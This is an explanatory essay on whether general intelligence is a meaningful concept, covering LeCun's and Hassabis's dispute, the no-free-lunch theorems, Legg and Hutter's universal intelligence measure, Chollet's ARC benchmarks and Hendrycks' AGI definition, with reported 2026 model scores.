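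LeCun and Hassabis disagree about the future less than their dispute suggests. In *Learning Abstractions*, an interview by LeCun and Manyika (2026), LeCun says he has no doubt that machines will one day be as intelligent as people in all domains, and that he objects only to the word "general". But his reasons for objecting include claims about people and mathematics that are either true or false.

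### What losing at chess proves

In the interview, LeCun points out that a $30 gadget can beat us at chess. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, argues that Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the best player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, since it is not particularly hard to write a program that plays much better. Carlsen's play is also roughly the limit of what human learning can achieve in chess, so more practice would not close the gap.

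This is good evidence that people cannot reach the highest possible level, but not that their abilities are narrow. A decathlete can lose to specialists in every event without being a specialist. LeCun's own explanation is that people lack speed and memory. These are limits on capacity and, as with mental arithmetic, they are not a sign of specialisation.

Legg and Hutter, who devised the universal intelligence measure, used chess to make the opposite point in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). If the rules changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat him in 1997, would be useless until engineers reworked it.

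Goldfeder and colleagues have a better argument in Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find easy, such as moving around, are hard for computers, while many that people find hard, such as chess, are easy for computers. If people learned everything through one general mechanism with no specialised help, the tasks they find hardest should roughly be those that need the most computation. The mismatch suggests that evolution gave people a lot of help with seeing and moving. But people must also have some way of learning chess, which none of their distant ancestors played, so the mismatch does not show that they have only specialised help.

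The invention of chess is weaker evidence for Hassabis's view than it seems, because people invent games that people can play. Togelius similarly argues that most of us could order a coffee or rent a car at almost any airport only because other people designed those tasks to suit minds like ours. Hassabis's other examples, science and the Boeing 747, are harder to explain this way because people didn't design the laws of aerodynamics, although it took many people to work them out.

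### The no-free-lunch theorem

LeCun's mathematical argument is that the no-free-lunch theorems rule out a completely general intelligence. In David Wolpert's 1996 version, a learner sees the correct labels for some cases and has to guess the labels of others. All learners do equally well on the unseen cases if their accuracy is averaged over every possible way of labelling the cases. With two possible labels, that average is 50%.

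An example with three points shows why. Each point is labeled 0 or 1, and a learner sees the first two labels and guesses the third. One rule is to repeat the second label, and another is to reverse it.

| Labels of the three points | "Repeat" guesses | "Reverse" guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 (right) | 1 (wrong) |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0 (wrong) | 1 (right) |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1 (wrong) | 0 (right) |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 (right) | 0 (wrong) |
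| 1, 0, 0 | 0 (right) | 1 (wrong) |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0 (wrong) | 1 (right) |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 (wrong) | 0 (right) |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 (right) | 0 (wrong) |

Both rules are right in four of the eight cases, and no rule can do better. Any two labels the learner sees fit two rows of the table, one ending in 0 and the other in 1. The learner can't tell which row it is in, so it makes the same guess for both and is right in only one.

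More data would not help. After 19 points that all have the label 1, the twentieth could still have either label, and the theorem counts both possibilities equally. Counting every labelling equally amounts to assuming that the labels already seen provide no information about the rest.

The result changes if some labellings are more likely than others. Suppose that 0, 0, 0 and 1, 1, 1 each occur 35% of the time, and the other six labellings 5% each. "Repeat" is then right 80% of the time and "reverse" only 20%. The theorem therefore rules out a learner that does well whatever the world is like, but not one that does well on a great many problems in a world with some regularity. An online explainer, *What are the no free lunch theorems*, points out that an AI has to perform well in only one universe, ours.

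*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the assumption behind the theorems absurd when applied to the real world, because it would make all general learning futile. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) replaces it with an assumption that gives simpler problems more weight, and proves that some learners do better than others under this new assumption. It measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the data. A short program can print a million 1s, but the results of a million coin flips almost certainly have no description much shorter than the full list.

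Nearly all possible data resemble the coin flips. At most one in 1,024 strings of 0s and 1s has a program 11 or more bits shorter than the string, so an equal average over all labellings is almost entirely an average over noise. LeCun similarly observes that almost everything is random by any measure of complexity, but this weakens his conclusion, because noise contains no pattern to learn and being unable to learn it is not a sign of specialisation.

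*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) investigates whether real subjects have enough in common for one learner to handle many of them. The researchers took networks designed to recognise images and trained them on tables of data about subjects such as airline delays and clicks on adverts, with the numbers rearranged as if they were pixels. The tables had no spatial structure, but the networks still learned rules that worked on new cases. The researchers also found that the language model GPT-3 assigned higher probabilities to simple number sequences than to complicated ones, and that similar models did so even before training.

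So a preference for simplicity can help with subjects that have little else in common. This supports Hassabis's position and empiricism more broadly, but it does not show that the preference is enough to learn grammar from as little speech as a child hears. The theorem doesn't support either side of the blank-slate dispute, since both a single broad bias and a collection of narrow ones could work in a world with regularities.

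Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that if a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, each task's share shrinks towards zero. This would be decisive if every task needed its own share, but a child who has learned to add does not have to learn every sum separately. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share structure, but point out that it can also do harm when they compete for the same part of a network. How often each happens is an empirical question.

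### Legg and Hutter's formula

The universal intelligence that Hassabis mentioned has an exact definition. Legg and Hutter began with an informal one, that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turned it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, which can be anything that chooses actions on the basis of what has happened so far.
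- μ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
- Σ means adding up the results for every environment that a computer program could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.
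- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit.
- Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence.

One of their examples of an environment is a game in which the player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins after a correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is to always guess one, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player will eventually notice and change its guess. The player is never told the goal and has to work out from the rewards what to do.

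Legg and Hutter explain in *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) that the environments need unequal weights because there are infinitely many of them. With these weights, a higher score does not always mean greater breadth. If there were just two environments, one with a 3-bit program and a weight of 1/8 and the other with a 5-bit program and a weight of 1/32, an agent that earned the full reward in the simpler environment and nothing in the other would score 0.125. An agent that earned 0.7 in the simpler environment and the full reward in the other would score only about 0.119.

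*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) notes that Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, scores highest and that the measure is too theoretical to use directly on real agents. No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general, and the value depends somewhat on the programming language. Togelius guesses that people would score low on any practical approximation. He may well be right, but the simplest environments count for so much that someone good at spotting simple patterns could do better than he expects.

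Hassabis is therefore right to distinguish universal intelligence from what people usually mean by general intelligence, because someone can be a very flexible learner and still fall far short of AIXI.

### What a person with a pencil can compute

Hassabis's claim relies on an idea from the mathematician Alan Turing. A Turing machine is an imaginary device that follows simple, fixed rules to read and write symbols on an endless tape. Turing proved in the 1930s that one such machine can run any program. A person with a pencil and unlimited paper can do the same by following the instructions one at a time. In this sense people can compute anything that computers can, including the moves of the best chess program.

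But following a program for a task is different from learning to do the task well. Someone working through a chess program by hand would produce excellent moves without needing to know they were for chess. A laptop is at least as close to a Turing machine as a brain is, but it learns nothing until someone installs a program that learns.

A person could also follow a learning program by hand, adjusting the numbers in a neural network on paper after every game. The network would gradually learn chess, but the skill would be in the numbers, so the person would still play badly without them. This is why Togelius attributes such achievements to the person and the filing cabinets together. The work would also be slow, since a person carrying out one instruction a second would need about 32 years for the billion that a computer can carry out in a second.

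Hassabis's claim is also too strong if we take "anything computable" literally. The following argument is similar to one the philosopher Hilary Putnam used in 1963. For any program that predicts the next digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s, there is a sequence in which every digit is the opposite of the program's prediction. A computer can generate this sequence by running the program and reversing each answer, so the sequence is computable, but the program gets every digit wrong. No amount of time, memory or data will help the program. If the brain is an approximate Turing machine, as Hassabis says, it has the same limitation.

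This matters little in practice, because nobody needs to predict a sequence constructed to make their program fail, and a different program could predict it perfectly. But it means that no program can learn every computable pattern, so a general learner has to be general over some narrower range.

Goldfeder and colleagues reply to Hassabis that real brains have finite memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. That is true, but it is also true of every physical computer, and most possible problems are noise. A more useful comparison would include only problems with a pattern someone might want to learn.

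### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI as the goal of AI research. They think any definition of the goal should be feasible (possible in theory), internally consistent (so that researchers call something general only if it is), and assessable (so that researchers can measure progress). They argue that every existing definition fails at least one of these conditions.

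| Definition | Their objection |
|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter: the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments | Not feasible, because no finite system could do well in every computable environment |
| Hassabis: a system that can do almost any cognitive task that people can | Not consistent, because people are not general and the definition leaves out physical tasks |
| OpenAI: highly autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than people | Not assessable, because the list of tasks keeps growing |

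The objection to Legg and Hutter is weak because they proposed a scale, and a scale can be useful even if nothing reaches the top of it. The better objection is that nobody can calculate the scores.

The proposed replacement is Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, or SAI. An AI has SAI if it can learn to outdo people at any task they can do, and can also learn useful tasks they cannot do. SAI is measured by how quickly the AI learns new skills. This measure has an advantage over a fixed list of skills because it separates the ability to learn from what a system already knows.

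But SAI does not clearly meet the three conditions any better. Suppose one system learns chess in an hour and cooking in a year, while another needs a month for each. Researchers can't say which adapts faster until they decide how much each skill matters. Of the tasks outside the human range, the proposal counts only those with "utility", a word Goldfeder and colleagues don't define. Outdoing people at everything they can do is also harder than matching them, so SAI is hardly more feasible than Hassabis's goal. It avoids inconsistency mainly by not using the word "general", and a system that achieved it would be AGI by most people's standards.

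They also argue that specialists will usually beat generalists, so one AI should work on proteins and a different one should do the laundry. They make an exception for generalists with specialised parts. Some AI models already work this way, passing each piece of input to a few of their many sub-networks. Tooby and Barrett describe the human mind similarly, as specialised systems that together produce flexible behaviour. But the sub-networks usually become specialised during training, so an empiricist could use the same example.

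### Generality by degree

The psychologist Steven Pinker considers the concept of general intelligence meaningless. He argues that a strategy is intelligent only in relation to a goal and an environment, so there are as many kinds of intelligence as there are goals and environments. In 2017 the technology writer Kevin Kelly likewise argued that intelligence has many dimensions and that people do not have general-purpose minds.

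One learning method can serve many goals, even though nothing can be best at everything. *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares Deep Blue, which could play only chess, with AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that mastered Go. AlphaGo's learning method was more general, since versions of it later set records at chess and did very well at Atari video games. The page says that generality "admits of degrees" and concedes that nobody yet has a mature theory of it.

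The AI researcher François Chollet also defends a limited kind of generality. In 2019 he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, given its built-in knowledge and its experience, and called human intelligence general only "in a limited sense". Goldfeder and colleagues regard "limited generality" as a contradiction. Ordinary usage supports Chollet, since we call a hospital general if it treats a wide range of illnesses, even though it doesn't treat animals.

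In the LessWrong page *Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky defines AGI as having the "significantly more generally applicable" intelligence that distinguishes people from chimpanzees. For example, bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a person can look at both and imagine a dam with a honeycomb structure.

A companion page, *General intelligence*, accepts that people are not perfectly general, since they learn to walk more easily than they learn calculus. It also describes problems that would defeat any general mind, such as recovering a text from its cryptographic hash, a code that is easy to calculate from the text but practically impossible to reverse. Someone who kept the original text could write a tiny program that prints it, while a far more intelligent system would fail. But such cases don't show that people are no more general than chimpanzees. The page also separates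 this kind of generality from the g factor. By analogy, we would not start by asking why some pigeons fly better than others if we wanted to find out how birds fly at all.

Yudkowsky's comparison is good evidence that people can learn a far wider range of things than chimpanzees can. The companion page goes further and argues that people must be better at some mental processes that many tasks share, because evolution did not prepare them separately for building ships, forging metal and fighting with swords. That is plausible, but Herrmann and Tomasello's comparison of children with apes suggests that a specialised talent for social learning, together with accumulated culture, might explain much of the difference.

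The remaining difficulty is measurement. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, agree that general intelligence comes in degrees, but deny that we can place every mind on a single scale. They argue that there are too many possible goals and environments, and no natural way to weight them, so two equally reasonable formulas might give the same system very different scores. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, concludes that a claim of generality is undefined until someone specifies the tasks, how often each comes up, how to score them, and what resources the system may use.

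Majumdar also argues that a tiny change in the mix of tasks can make a system lose its status as an AGI. This is mainly a problem for definitions that set a pass mark rather than treat general intelligence as a matter of degree. If scores run from 0 to 1, replacing 1% of the tasks can change the average by at most 0.01, so only a system just above the pass mark could lose its status.

The choice of weights also matters less in some comparisons than in others. Imagine that Deep Blue scores 1 at chess and 0 at everything else on a list, while a person scores 0.2 at chess and 0.8 at everything else. If chess counts for a share *w* of the total, Deep Blue's average is *w* and the person's is 0.8 − 0.6*w*. Deep Blue has the higher average only if chess counts for more than half the total, so the person would be more general on almost any reasonable list. Comparing a person with an AI that is better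 at mathematics and worse at housework would be much harder, because reasonable weights could favour either.

How general people seem depends just as much on the resources they are allowed. Togelius insists on judging the unaided mind, which makes people look narrow. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* observes that people come closer to general intelligence when they have computers or work in organisations. Neither choice is wrong, but anyone who cites the 747 as evidence of human generality has to count the paper, the computers and the several generations of engineers it took to build it.

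"More general than" is a meaningful comparison once the tasks and resources are stated, and none of LeCun's arguments refutes this. But the comparison only describes what a system can do or learn. It does not establish whether the system relies on one general mechanism or many specialised ones.

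## Testing machines for general ability

Comparing how general two systems are requires a list of tasks and a way to score them. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that AI tests should measure how efficiently a system learns to do things that neither it nor its developers had prepared for. Most tests instead measure skill, which developers can produce at almost any single task by writing enough knowledge into a program or training it on enough data.

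### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet's definition relates skill to three other quantities. Priors are what a system has before it starts on a task, experience is the practice it gets, and generalisation difficulty is how far the test differs from the practice. Roughly, the credit for mastering a task is its generalisation difficulty divided by the sum of priors and experience. A system that needs twice as much of both as another to reach the same skill gets half the credit.

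The difficulty depends on two programs, the shortest that does perfectly on the practice cases and the shortest that does well enough on the test. It is the amount of new code needed to turn the first into the second, divided by the length of the second. If the second program is 100 bits long and the change takes 30 bits, the difficulty is 0.3. If the practice program already works on the test, the difficulty is zero and a system gets no credit for the task. Nobody can calculate these lengths in general, so the formula can guide the design of tests but can't serve as one.

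Chollet rejects both the blank slate and the idea that the mind is made only of hard-coded programs. He compares intelligence with physical fitness. Human bodies evolved on the savannah but can also swim, climb Everest and play basketball, though they would be useless on Venus. One of his examples of the mind's limits is finding a route through a set of points. People can quickly find nearly the shortest route through a small number of points by eye, but when asked for the longest, they do worse than a simple program that always goes to the farthest remaining point. Both tasks use the same points and make similar demands on memory, so this is better evidence of specialisation than our trouble with long multiplication. But practice might also explain the difference, since people take short routes all their lives and rarely have reason to look for long ones.

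To test machines, Chollet made a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). They assume only priors about objects, agents, small numbers and simple geometry, which are close to core knowledge. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change, and the solver has to produce the "after" grid for a new "before" grid. In one puzzle, a red shape moves towards a blue shape until they touch. Here is a simplified version with a single row of squares, where R is red and B is blue.

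| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | R · · · B | · · · R B |
| Example 2 | B · · R · | B R · · · |
| Example 3 | · R · B · | · · R B · |

The first example fits the rule "move red three squares to the right", but the second rules this out because red moves left. In all three, red moves towards blue and stops beside it. If the test grid has a red square at the top of a column and a blue one at the bottom, the answer is to put red just above blue. None of the examples showed a vertical move, so a learner who had concluded that red slides sideways would be stuck, but the test is easy for anyone who saw one object moving to meet another.

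Solvers must get every square right, and in the original test they had three attempts. Real grids have up to 900 squares. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorising old answers doesn't help.

The claim that these priors are innate is more doubtful. The chick experiments support an innate expectation that objects persist, but the evidence from babies is weaker. An adult who solves an ARC puzzle has also had decades of practice with objects, diagrams and games, which the test does not count.

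### From puzzles to games

The best entry in the first ARC competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles. A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, came out in March 2025, and that year's winning team scored 24%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2 in 2026, led by Yi-Chia Chen with 91.25%.

Some of the progress on these puzzles may have come from practice. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded and which runs the tests, suspects that AI companies trained their models on huge numbers of similar puzzles, deliberately or not. A developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the answers and learn from the successes, millions of times. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 correctly treated 3 as green and 6 as magenta while solving a puzzle, though nobody had told it which colour each number stood for.

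ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and has a few possible actions but no instructions, and has to find out what the actions do and what counts as winning. The score for each level depends on how many actions the player takes compared with a good human player. The ratio is squared, so a model that needs 100 actions where the person needed 10 scores 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, a model that completes only the first three, but as efficiently as the person, scores 40%, because those levels carry 6 of the 15 points. If it takes twice as many actions on each, it scores 10%.

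The foundation tests models in two ways. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the adapted setup, it also keeps its earlier reasoning, and the software condenses the history when it gets too long.

| Model | Date | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
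| GPT-6.2 Astra | By December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | By December 2026 | 81.2% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | By December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The July figure comes from *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the September figures from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the last three rows from Faisal.

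The gap between the two setups has caused some argument. The title of Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026) overstates the role of the harness, the software that passes information to the model and carries out its actions. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% without the extra help. A person playing a game also remembers what they were thinking one move earlier, so the adapted setup is arguably the fairer comparison with people.

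Researchers built a software harness designed around the games after studying three of them. In one game, the harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%, but much of the intelligence behind that score came from the people who built it. In another game, the model scored 0% with or without the harness.

### What a perfect score proves

ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. It worked out the rules of unfamiliar games, wrote them down in its own shorthand and used them to plan its moves. This is good evidence that a model can learn something new without being shown how, at least in this kind of game.

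By Chollet's own definition, however, a perfect score does not establish high intelligence. That definition measures skill relative to prior knowledge and experience, but the score counts only actions inside the game. It excludes what the model learned in training and the computing it used. The standard run cost about $26,000 for 55 games, or roughly $475 a game.

The human standard is also less demanding than it sounds. When the foundation says that people can solve all the games, it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. A typical person would not score 100%.

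A high score also doesn't prove breadth, because narrow systems can do well on these tests. In Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, a small network trained from scratch on about a thousand puzzles solved 44% of the original test's public puzzles but could do nothing else. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program without a neural network that uses built-in detectors for core-knowledge patterns. It solved 13% of ARC-AGI-2's public puzzles, using 30 seconds of ordinary computing per puzzle. Chollet had recommended building core knowledge into AI, and this result suggests that doing so lets a program run with little computation. But learned systems have scored far higher, so hand-built core knowledge does not seem necessary.

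*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that ARC may measure only a talent for one class of puzzle. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls the result impressive but not proof of AGI, and thinks the key question is how robust the ability is outside such games. Evidence that these models have broad ability has to come from their performance on other tasks.

The foundation designs each new version of ARC-AGI around tasks that people can do and current AI can't. It is now working on ARC-AGI-4, which will test whether a system can invent new ideas. Choosing such tasks is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but a low score mostly shows that an AI differs from people. People would look narrow too if the test used tasks that are easy for AI and impossible for people.

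### Ten human abilities

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) compare machines with people more directly in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. They identify these abilities using the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a hierarchy that psychologists derived from factor analysis of human test scores. They test ten broad abilities, each worth 10%, so an AI that scored 100% would be an AGI.

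| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve problems in algebra or calculus | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning on the spot | Plan a trip that meets several conditions | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse it | 2% | 4% |
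| Storing long-term memories | Name a person met yesterday | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | List many uses for a pencil, and avoid inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Find the path through a maze | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | React quickly to a signal | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Hendrycks and colleagues call such profiles "jagged". GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics but none for storing long-term memories.

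These 2025 scores are now old. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still used them in November 2026, although much stronger models had come out. GPT-5 got no credit for adaptation, the ability to work out an unstated rule from being told "right" or "wrong". ARC-AGI-3 requires a very similar ability, so the newest models would probably do better.

The total depends on how we combine the ten scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that a simple average lets strength in one area make up for a serious failure in another, and proposes averages in which low scores reduce the total more. One of these, the geometric mean, multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root. GPT-5 scored zero for storing memories, so its total would fall from 57% to zero. The simple average measures how much of the list GPT-5 can do, while the geometric mean comes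 closer to measuring whether it could replace a person whose job uses everything on the list.

Factor analysis detects only differences between people, so a list of abilities based on it may leave out those that all healthy people share. The factors may also be wrong for machines. Krakauer and others found that AI models' scores rise together too, but that does not mean the scores divide into the same ten abilities.

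### Generality or human likeness

GPT-5 wrote useful software despite scoring zero for storing memories, whereas a person who could remember nothing from the day before would struggle to hold a job. Chilson and Schwitzgebel would call this "strange intelligence". They define an intelligence as strange to the extent that it combines abilities and failures in ways we don't expect, and familiar to the extent that it thinks and acts as we do.

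An adversarial image is a picture altered so slightly that people see no change, yet a network that labelled the original correctly confidently gives the altered one the wrong label. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that the networks were responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't see. Critics had taken the mistakes as proof that the networks never understood what they were looking at. But people also make absurd mistakes when they look at optical illusions, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence.

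Chilson and Schwitzgebel infer that neither one bizarre failure nor success at one kind of task, such as an IQ test, shows whether an AI has general intelligence. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics, but scored under 8% on games that many people finish in a few minutes. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI attributed much of the failure to the setup, which had discarded the model's earlier reasoning. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the ARC puzzles, cites evidence that people and AI systems have difficulty with different tasks.

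The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell thinks researchers still lack adequate methods for measuring what machines can do. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Mitchell calls AI a form of "alien intelligence" and recommends borrowing methods from psychologists who study babies and animals, since they cannot ask their subjects what they think. As a warning, Mitchell cites Clever Hans, a horse in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof. Hans answered correctly only when someone in view knew the answer and unknowingly signalled when to stop. Giving the horse more sums under the same conditions would not have revealed this. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst discovered it by changing the conditions, for example by having people ask questions they could not answer themselves.

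The same approach would improve both AI tests. A high score on a set of games is much more informative if the model still plays well after researchers change the display, the controls or the kind of goal.

The test by Hendrycks and colleagues therefore measures how much of the human range an AI covers, which is reasonable and fits their definition. It measures generality only if we assume that the human range is the one that matters. An AI could become far more general by learning to do things no person can, without changing its score. Goldfeder and colleagues call the definition "unnecessarily narrow" for this reason. Chollet defends using people as the standard, arguing that human tasks are the only ones we know how to test properly. He is probably right in practice, but the result should then be called human-level breadth.

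### General models doing specialists' work

Goldfeder and colleagues support their claim that specialists usually beat general-purpose AI with examples from biology and business. Organisms adapted to many environments are rarely the best adapted to any one of them, and a company abandons an AI if a rival system does the job better. Their main example from AI is AlphaFold. DeepMind designed it to predict the shapes of proteins, and it did so far more accurately than earlier methods.

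Mathematics is now a strong counterexample. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. No program built only for proving theorems had proved it, while Claude also writes software and answers everyday questions. Alpöge is a specialist and guided the approach, so the proof does not show what Claude could have done alone. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that another general-purpose model scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics problems.

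A general model can also use specialized systems instead of competing with them. If asked to design a protein, it could use AlphaFold to predict the shape of each candidate, as a human biologist might, and a good design would then be a success for both kinds of system.

Specialised systems sometimes outperform general ones, but not always. Goldfeder and colleagues make an exception for general models with specialised parts. This makes their claim hard to refute, because they could explain any general model's success by saying that it had specialised internally. They also concede most of what their opponents want, because if one training method can produce a system with one part that is expert at mathematics and another that is expert at programming, the method is general even if the parts are not.

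### Robots

LeCun, who co-wrote the argument for specialists, also objects that AI's success with language and mathematics has not carried over to the physical world. AI models can pass professional exams, but robots cannot learn household chores as easily as a child does, or learn to drive in a few dozen hours, as a teenager can. Goldfeder and colleagues mention a test proposed by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine must walk into a kitchen it has never seen and make a cup of coffee.

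This is a good objection to calling today's models as general as people. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out movement and touch because they want to measure the mind rather than the body. But deciding how to grip a wet cup is also mental work, and if Sauerbrei and Pruszynski are right, controlling movement occupies most of the neurons in the human nervous system. An AI could score 100% on the ten abilities and still be unable to do much of what a brain does.

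The objection is weaker evidence about whether the models' way of learning is general. *ARC-AGI-3* suggests that current reasoning models do best where they have plenty of relevant knowledge and where something can check their answers exactly. Mathematics meets both conditions, since there are centuries of written proofs and a computer can check each step. By contrast, nobody has recorded in similar detail how a cup feels as it starts to slip, and a robot that learns to handle cups by trial and error will break some. The gap between the models' mathematical and physical skills may therefore come from the available data rather than the learning method.

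Robots would support the case for specialists only if machines built just for housework did much better than general-purpose models controlling the same arms and cameras, after the same amount of practice. Comparing a robot's clumsiness with a language model's skill at mathematics cannot show whether they would.
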